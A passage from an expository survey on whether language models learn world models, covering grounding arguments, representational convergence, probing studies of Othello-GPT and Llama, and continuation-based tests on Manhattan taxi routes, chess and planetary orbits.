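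These experiments show how the mirror-image problem could be solved with only a few labelled examples, because a network that has learned from text how the directions relate to one another only has to find out which way round they go. A defender of the grounding argument can reply that the grids and colour codes were also text, so GPT-3 had only matched symbols to more symbols.

Other researchers have therefore compared language models with networks that train on images. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", according to which networks come to represent the world in the same way as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. They based it partly on a comparison of neighbours. Take 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture *i*, find the *k* other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to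 it, and the *k* captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k

The score is averaged over all the pictures, and a score of 1 means that the two models agree on every neighbour. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that more capable language models scored higher. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects even subtle distinctions that people make. Some advocates of learning from language alone have taken the hypothesis as support. They reason that if every kind of data leads to the same representation of the world, one may as well use the most convenient kind.

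*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough criticism so far. The researchers compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama and got a score of 0.135 on the 1,024 pictures. This means the two models shared an average of between one and two neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour. When the researchers searched for the same pictures' neighbours among 15 million, the score fell to 0.008, or less than a tenth of a neighbour out of ten. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

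The score held steady between models that worked with the same kind of data, so a larger collection doesn't lower it for every pair. Koepke and colleagues explain the fall between vision and language models with the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the closest match in both models may be the only other car. Among millions of pictures, the closest match is a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. When the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. So the two kinds of network agree on broad categories, but on this evidence they arrange the items within them differently.

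Koepke and colleagues also found that, in the original set-up, the score stopped rising with recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the score keeps rising with newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do. Both papers can be right, because better captions may restore the rising trend without making the two kinds of model agree on details. Koepke and colleagues found no such detailed agreement even when they tried richer captions.

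Researchers also disagree about which comparison to trust. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes how Gröger and colleagues measured the similarity two networks show when their inputs are paired at random, then corrected the scores for it. According to Koepke and colleagues, this removed most of the evidence for overall similarity but left the agreement about which inputs are neighbours. They don't think the remaining agreement is enough to support detailed convergence, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure.

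The text-only model in these comparisons had some help, because a person had looked at each picture to write its caption. The scores are also poor evidence of whether the models are accurate. Two models can differ while both being right about every car, if one groups cars by make and the other by pose, and two models can agree because they share a mistake. DINOv2 also cannot stand in for an agent, because it learned from a fixed collection of images.

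### What images, sound and tools change

Many current models also take in pictures, sound and the output of tools, so Bender and Koller's claim, which covers only systems trained on form alone, doesn't apply to them. Bender and Koller still need not accept that these models grasp meaning, because they define meaning by what speakers intend. A photograph of a coconut doesn't show whether the castaway who mentions one is hungry or wants something to throw.

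Harnad could not easily reject images altogether, because his remedy in 1990 was a neural network that learned to sort sensory input under the right names, and training on captioned pictures comes close to that. But he asks for more than recognition. In *Language Writ Large* he contrasts the ordinary Turing test with a robotic version, in which a machine must also match people in dealing with the things it talks about, and a chatbot that accepts photographs doesn't meet that standard.

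Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect words to the world. In their view, CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, ties one set of vectors to another, and nothing in its training gives it the function of being right about the world. They also imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Even this network would be connected to the world only through other people's contact with it. Their verdict on CLIP seems harsh, though. A caption that matches a photograph is usually true of the scene, so matching is at least as good a standard as a human rater's opinion.

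When a language model uses tools, events can produce the text it reads without a person describing them. If it runs a program and gets a message that a file is missing, the missing file caused that message. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's criteria, it matters whether the model learned from such results. They discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so they conclude that the robot's body did nothing to ground the model's words. They are much more confident that an agent in a simulated 3D environment had grounded words. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received the object's name as text, for example "This is a dax", and it later earned a reward for picking up the right one. A model trained by reinforcement learning with tools is more like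 that agent than like SayCan, at least for words about files and programs.

### Reference and accuracy

Whether a system's words refer to anything is a different question from whether its predictions come true. Suppose the town replaces every street name in its traffic log with a number before giving the log to a contractor. A network trained on this version has no words for the bridge or the station, and many philosophers would deny that its numbers refer to anything for the network itself. It still gives a local driver who takes 4417 a 0.9 probability of crossing quickly, just as it would with the names left in. Conversely, the child who thinks Ulan Bator is a mountain is referring to the city, even though her belief about it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that accuracy doesn't matter for their purpose, since an animal that flees from every rustle represents predators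 even though it is usually mistaken.

Søgaard's identical models give the same answers to every question about coconuts, even if only one of them refers to coconuts. The grounding argument could therefore be sound without establishing the agency claim that language models have a poor world model. Establishing that claim would also require the premise that a system without grounding will make worse predictions.

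Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like this. But a catapult built from a plausible answer may still fall apart, so the answer has to be tested by building it.

A better reason to expect worse predictions from text is that it lacks some of the information. The imaginary implants would record how hard people push a door and how a full cup moves in the hand, which hardly anyone writes down. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the gap between such recordings and text as one of degree. Text might contain nearly everything about chess openings and very little about full cups, so the gap has to be measured separately for each subject.

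## What probes find inside language models

Researchers can measure part of this gap by looking inside a network. As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the world from them, such as which squares of a game board are occupied. Companies don't publish the activations of models such as ChatGPT, so outside researchers mostly probe small networks of their own or language models with public weights.

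### How probing works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the town's traffic forecaster, which learned only from journey logs, encodes whether the bridge is jammed. She runs it on the logs of 1,000 past mornings and saves the activations of one layer, which gives her a vector x for each morning. She labels each morning "jammed" or "clear" from the radio station's records, which the forecaster never saw. On 800 of the mornings she trains the simplest kind of probe, a linear one:

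P(jammed) = σ(w · x + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the forecaster. She then tests the probe on the other 200 mornings.

Suppose the probe classifies 95% of the test mornings correctly. Guessing would score 50%, because the bridge is jammed on half of all mornings. But even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, which a probe can use, so the researcher trains another probe on an untrained copy of the forecaster. If that probe scores 80%, the forecaster's training accounts for only 15 of the 95 points. She can also shuffle the labels among the mornings and train a new probe. A score well above 50% would then suggest a fault in the test, such as the same mornings appearing in both the training and test sets.

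A good probe score with clean controls shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Mitchell observes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that nobody understands well what does the reading inside a network.

An activation edit can test whether the forecaster uses the information the probe finds. The researcher changes the activations partway through the computation, until the probe's output changes from a jammed bridge to a clear one. She then lets the forecaster finish and checks whether it now predicts quicker crossings. Researchers often take the replacement activations from the same network's run on a different input, a method the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls activation patching.

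### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing experiments use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records only where the players put their discs, so to find the colour of the disc on a given square, a reader has to work out every change since the start.

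In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It wasn't told the rules or shown the board, and wasn't even told that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

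Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at best, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% at best on an untrained network.

To edit the encoded board, Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the change at each later layer because the network partly reversed it. If the altered board allows ten legal moves, the network's ten most probable moves should be exactly those, so they counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, and edited ones averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.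 The network can't have memorised moves for those boards, so the results are good evidence that it computes its moves from the encoded board.

The probe might have worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the colours from any faithful record of the moves. The main reason to doubt this is that the same probe failed on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves.

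The sceptic was partly right, though. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probe's extra layer had been converting the model's encoding into disc colours. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, and a linear probe can't convert these labels into colours. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but at most 75.0% accurate with colours.

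This also made the edits much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed vector d to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

That left an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" vector to remove a disc left 0.02.

Later work extended the probing results to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it harder to argue that a probe learns the board during its own training instead of finding it in the model.

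Results from chess models are a reason not to generalise too far. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on lists of moves. In most of them, the board that the probe read off had no causal role in predicting the next move. In one test, an opponent always chose the legal move after which the probe's board was most wrong. If the models relied on that board, this should have led to many illegal replies. In all twelve models trained on random games, it led to fewer illegal replies than random moves did. The probes may have missed a board used earlier in the network, though, because they read the last layer, by which point a network has nearly finished computing its move. In Othello-GPT, the edits worked best when they began in the middle layers.

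### One board model or many local rules

Researchers disagree about how the network arrives at its board, even in Othello-GPT. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the network combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake.

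The same seems to hold for choosing moves. In three of the layers, the post's authors found neurons that almost perfectly detect 75.2% of the 1,036 local disc patterns that make a move legal. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single rule matters much. The authors can't rule out that the network has also learned one compact algorithm.

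Commenters on the post replied that any parallel computation would look like this. A processor that runs a short program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, and if all the checks ran at once, nobody could recognize the program from them. Othello-GPT also can't update the board one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. Rules that are usually right, with later corrections, may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

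The dispute is about how the network computes the board, not whether it represents one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the agreed view that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board becomes correct. Edits to the board still worked in that part of the game, so the network probably uses a shortcut alongside the board computation.

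Local rules matter for the agency claim because they can fail in rare positions where a general procedure would not. According to the post, Othello-GPT makes mistakes that a simple program never would, despite its 25 million parameters. A version trained on championship games accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

### Places and dates

The world of Othello is a board of 64 squares. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world inside Meta's Llama-2 models. Current models are far stronger, so the numbers are out of date, but researchers still argue over the data. The experiments used base models, which makes them a fair test of what a model can learn from text alone.

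Gurnee and Tegmark gave language models names such as "Caspian Sea" and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations on the last token. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it hadn't trained on (R² = 0.911). Probes did nearly as well at predicting the years in which historical figures died (0.835) and much worse at locating places within New York City (0.359).

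Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection, that the map may come from the probe rather than the model. If the model encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn one position per country, put every French town in the middle of France and still score well. They therefore trained probes on data with one country missing and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50%. The share was 7.1% normally and 16.4% for missing countries. When the missing area was a New York borough, it rose from 26.2% to 43.3%, close to chance. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own.

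They also tested whether the model uses what the probes found. When they forced a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model to different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a song, a film and a book.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises the country objection again, with a better control. It applies probes to static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that summarise which words a word tends to appear near. These also predicted coordinates and years of death. Language models did better, but where the study could examine their advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Much less of it came from ordering them within a country or century, which is what people need a map or timeline for. Much of the remaining advantage came from working out which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for Wikipedia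 entries, which already identify the person or place, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

Names of nearby places occur together more often than names of distant ones, which probably explains why word statistics contain a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that in word-embedding models this pattern is enough to arrange places on a curved sheet and dates along a curve, and finds similar shapes in larger language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since used a probe that fits curves to find release dates arranged this way in Llama-2-7B.

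A map isn't a poor world model just because it was made from word counts, though the title *World Properties without World Models* suggests otherwise. Surveyors also made good maps from measurements between pairs of points. The finding about fine detail is a stronger objection. A system that could place Lyon and Marseille in France but not identify which is further north would have a poor model of France, whatever that model was built from. Larger models may do better on fine detail, since the New York score rose from 0.219 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.359 in the largest.

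### Newer models at work

An agent has to keep track of things that change while the model reads, unlike the location of Lyon. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents built on open Qwen models on tasks that involved tracking whether files were locked. From layer 22 of Qwen3-8B onwards, a linear probe separated locked from unlocked files almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a random example of one state gets a higher score than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) The researchers then took 120 pairs of prompts in which the file's state differed and copied activations from one prompt in each pair to the other. Copying only the part that lay along one direction shifted the answer about as much as copying everything, while copying the part along a random direction had no effect.

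This repeats Othello-GPT's result in a general-purpose language model. But the paper cautions that such an edit shows that one direction is enough to shift the output, while the model may normally rely on other directions too. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes too far in saying that patching allows "definitive causal claims".

The location of an edit also affects what it can show. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that models can encode the direction of cause and effect even when they answer yes-or-no questions about it incorrectly. The researchers took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced the activations on the last token with those from another question, usually one with the same causal structure. The model then answered 57.1% correctly, compared with 31.0% when the replacement came from a random question. But they made the swap at the network's last block,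 after which the model does little except turn the activations into a word, so it may simply have given the other question's answer.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that a language model can contain information that has little effect on its output. The paper studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models. If a model plans its rhyme, its activations at the line break should already contain information about it. Probes found signs of such planning in every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the line break, the rhyme changed in Gemma-3-27B and hardly at all in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

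### From states to transitions

Representations of a file's lock or an Othello board describe a state, but planning also requires a transition model, which predicts how actions change that state. One could argue that a network can't keep a board up to date without working out what each move does. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs have just changed colour. When they removed that signal for one disc, the network mostly played as if the disc hadn't changed, and its errors, measured against a board with that disc unchanged, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

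So the network computes the effects of moves that players have made, but it may not have a reusable part that takes any board and any move and returns the next board. Its eight layers work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes rules that each do part of this computation for particular squares.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether Othello-GPT encodes the rules of the game as well as the board. Their linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished moves that were illegal because the square was occupied, because they trapped no discs, or because only the opponent could make them. The activations also changed by an unusual amount around illegal moves, and a detector based on the size of that change reached an AUROC of about 0.68 without using labels. Cao and colleagues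 did not edit the activations, so they don't know whether the network uses this information. Detecting illegal moves also doesn't show that the network can predict what a legal move would do.

Better evidence for transitions comes from sequences with a hidden state. For example, a bridge might tend to stay jammed or clear from one hour to the next, while an observer sees only whether drivers arrive early or late. The best forecaster keeps a probability that the bridge is jammed and updates it after each arrival using Bayesian filtering, which includes a transition model, a description of how the hidden state changes over time. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf language models come to encode probabilities of this kind while reading such sequences in a prompt. Because their weights don't change, the models would need to learn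 from the prompt how the hidden state changes. However, these processes are small and artificial, and the models only read the sequences without acting on the processes that produce them.

Planning problems come closer to testing what an agent needs. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains probes to predict whether the next action in a partial plan is allowed and which facts would be true after it. A model that encoded those facts would be predicting the action's effects, since nobody has carried out the plan. Showing that the model uses those predictions to choose its actions would still require editing its activations.

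### What probing supports

Part 1 of the agency claim was that language models lack a good world model. If that means they have no state representations, it is false for Othello-GPT and for the Qwen agents that track locked files. If it means they lack transition models, the evidence so far is suggestive and comes from small, artificial settings. None of these experiments shows a causal model that covers actions nobody has taken.

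Othello-GPT also learned passively, so a model can form a state representation without pursuing goals. Its data were unusually helpful, though, because random play reaches positions that good players avoid. When Li and colleagues trained the network on championship games instead, it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe's error rate rose from 1.7% to 9.4%. The championship dataset was also much smaller, at about 140,000 games, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the experts' choices. Most text, like the championship games, comes from people pursuing their own goals.

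Probing is better at refuting part 1 than at confirming it, because a probe can fail even when the encoding exists. In 2022 the linear probes failed to find a simple encoding of the board in Othello-GPT. A year later, Nanda and colleagues found one in the same network by changing the labels.

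## Tests of whether a predictor has learned the underlying structure

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of probes by studying a predictor's output instead of its activations. For example, they can count how often its next step is legal, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. But a predictor can get an almost perfect score on this test without keeping track of anything.

### Legal moves from an empty model

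*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified form of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until the grid is full, and the only rule is that nobody can use a full column. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn contains no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full in only one of those 1,001 cases. All seven columns are therefore open on (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of possible boards, where the model can't make an illegal move.

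Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor has the right structure if it allows exactly the legal next steps in every situation. The Connect-4 example shows that a predictor can come very close to this standard and still have nothing like the right structure. Checking single steps is a weak test because different situations often allow the same next steps and differ only in which longer sequences they allow. In one pair of boards from the paper, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one of them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

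### Testing whole continuations

The remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states, in which each token leads from one state to exactly one next state. Board games and street maps fit this description. If the automaton has no duplicate states, the theorem implies that any two states differ in at least one sequence that can legally follow. Let L(h) be the set of all legal continuations after a history h. Then

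L(h₁) = L(h₂) exactly when h₁ and h₂ lead to the same state.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the predictor allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the predictor correctly identifies which continuations are allowed after one but not the other.

A smaller version of the town has a single street with four junctions, called A, B, C and D from west to east. A car starts at A, and each move takes it one junction east (E) or west (W). It can't go west from A or east from D. The histories E and EEW both take the car to B, while EE takes it to C. Both directions are legal at B and at C, so no single move distinguishes these junctions. The continuation EE does, because it is legal from B but would take the car off the end of the street from C.

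Two faulty predictors make different mistakes. The careless one always allows both directions. The counting one gets W right, but it allows E whenever the history contains fewer than three Es, ignoring that a W moves the car back.

| Question | Truth | Careless predictor | Counting predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single moves are legal after E, EEW or EE? | E and W | E and W | E and W |
| Is EE legal after E? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
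| Is EE legal after EEW? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is EE legal after EE? | No | Yes | No |

Both predictors get every move in the table right. The careless predictor passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but it can't distinguish B from C. The counting predictor uses the right continuation to distinguish B from C, but it fails the compression test because its answers at B depend on how the car got there.

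A real language model gives every token some probability, so the tester has to decide how small a probability counts as "not allowed". Vafa and colleagues used 1% and also tried other values. Balogh and Jelasity object that any such threshold is ad hoc, and their chess test doesn't use one.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a graph of Manhattan's streets, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides, and wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without giving them a map.

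The researchers generated three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All three networks looked excellent when judged by single turns. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The networks looked worse on the new tests, and also when the researchers sometimes replaced a network's turn with a random legal one, as if a driver had met a roadblock.

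| Training routes | Number of rides | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

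A perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests. Distinction recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing. Detours at 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path network's share of valid routes to 69%.

Even the random-walk network seemed to have learned a strange map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of points and used an algorithm to draw the streets those routes implied. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but the map still included streets that the network labelled north-west but that ran east, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a control, the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

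The variety of the routes probably matters more than their number. The random-walk network had the most data, which could explain why it did best. But the noisy-shortest-path network did no better overall than the shortest-path network, even though it was the same size and had over ten times as many rides. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

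All of this training was passive, including the random walks, which complicates the agency claim. An agent that drove only to reach its destinations would produce a log much like the shortest paths, so it would also have to explore to produce something like the random walks. A script can generate random walks from an existing map, which these researchers had, but in an unmapped city someone has to drive the routes to collect the data.

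### A good map and a lost driver

Some of the random-walk network's failures came from stopping its training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still changing after the first pass. With ordinary next-token training, the compression score reached 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours were introduced at 75% of turns.

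They then changed the training objective. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has no particular need to keep a running summary of where it is. Teoh and colleagues added a small network g that had to predict the transformer's next internal state from its present state h and the next token x:

ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training penalised the gap between this prediction and the actual next state. Since hₜ was g's only information about the past, the transformer had to put everything relevant into it. This effectively trained a transition model alongside the predictor, and it raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours to 95%. Training the transformer to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% under detours but didn't improve compression. These gains came from changing the training objective while using the same passive data.

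Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the original random-walk network and concluded that its map was good all along. They found a direction in its activations for each intersection. In one experiment, they edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. When they used a random intersection's direction instead, it did so 8% of the time.

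In another experiment, they inserted the encoding of an intersection, fed in a legal turn and measured which intersection's encoding grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. This is more direct evidence of a transition model than the Othello experiments provided, because the researchers supplied the state and the action, and the network produced the next state.

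Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network makes illegal turns because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can take over, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens most when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, success in their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

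This account also casts doubt on the control. A driver who has a good map but is mistaken about where he is makes different errors from someone who occasionally mislabels a street, so random mistakes in correct routes couldn't rule out a good map. The compression test has a similar weakness. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both histories identified the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, along the continuations.

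The difference may not matter much to someone who needs a forecast, because a network that misplaces the taxi predicts badly even if its map is good. Of the long test rides, 8.5% included an illegal turn. The defence also doesn't apply to the networks trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.6% of intersections from the random-walk network, but only 12.7% from the shortest-path network and 17.1% from the noisy one.

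### Opponents that look for mistakes

Random detours expose a gap only by chance. Balogh and Jelasity deliberately searched for gaps in their 24 chess models. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

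The researchers then had a program play White against each model from 1,000 openings. On each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

No model was sound. The model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of its games against this program, compared with 67.3% when White moved at random. Some of these mistakes were related to the length of the game. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many models became unreliable in longer games, which suggests that they had not fully separated the rules of chess from other patterns in their training data.

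A model trained on 16 million human games looked much better, making an illegal move in fewer than 40% of its games against the searching program. When the researchers began games with random legal moves that were not in its training data, that share rose to 66.7% after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model's own good moves normally keep the game in positions similar to those it was trained on. If so, its good play hides gaps in its knowledge of the rules, just as efficient driving hid the gaps in the taxi networks' maps.

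A game counted as a failure after a single illegal move, and the program could read the probability of every possible reply, which gives it a great advantage over an ordinary opponent, so these percentages don't measure how wrong the models are. Against random moves, increasing the training data from 500,000 random games to ten million cut the failure rate from 95.4% to 67.3%.

### What a predictor extrapolates from

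A good world model should also help a predictor with tasks it was never trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the test doesn't read activations.

Suppose the four junctions on the street are each painted red or blue at random, and a trained predictor is given the example that the journey E ends at a blue junction. If it extrapolates from the map, it should predict that EEW also ends at a blue junction, but the example should not affect its guess about EE, which ends elsewhere. If it extrapolates from something else, such as the last letter of the journey, its guesses will depend on that instead. The researchers fine-tune the predictor (train it a little further) on a small set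 of such examples, record its guesses about new journeys, and repeat this with many different colourings. If the predictor uses the map, journeys to the same junction should get the same colour across these trials, and journeys to different junctions should often get different ones.

On Othello, a transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer on identical boards and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It was worse at telling boards apart when they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks tend to group states by which next moves they allow. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, but that network also encoded almost every intersection separately. The grouping also made mistakes less harmful, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns still makes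 a legal turn.

Training on Othello taught the transformer something useful about the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never trained on the game.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known use of the test is in physics. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity, which also governs tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with R² above 0.9999.

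They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, its predictions were poor. In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

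The formulas changed from sample to sample and none resembled Newton's, which matters more than the cosines in them. The cosines mean little because the search program was allowed to use them and will fit something to any set of bad predictions. A fair objection to asking for the force is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network can't learn the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses don't change, the network then had to work out only how the force varied with distance.

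An objection that is harder to answer is that the network didn't need to learn anything beyond Kepler's laws to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. The network could predict a planet's path correctly by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and following it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that changes to the network could produce Newtonian structure. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its encoding of the bins was only a rough map of space (R² of about 0.86). Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted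 planets flew off or fell into the sun, so the researchers also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors.

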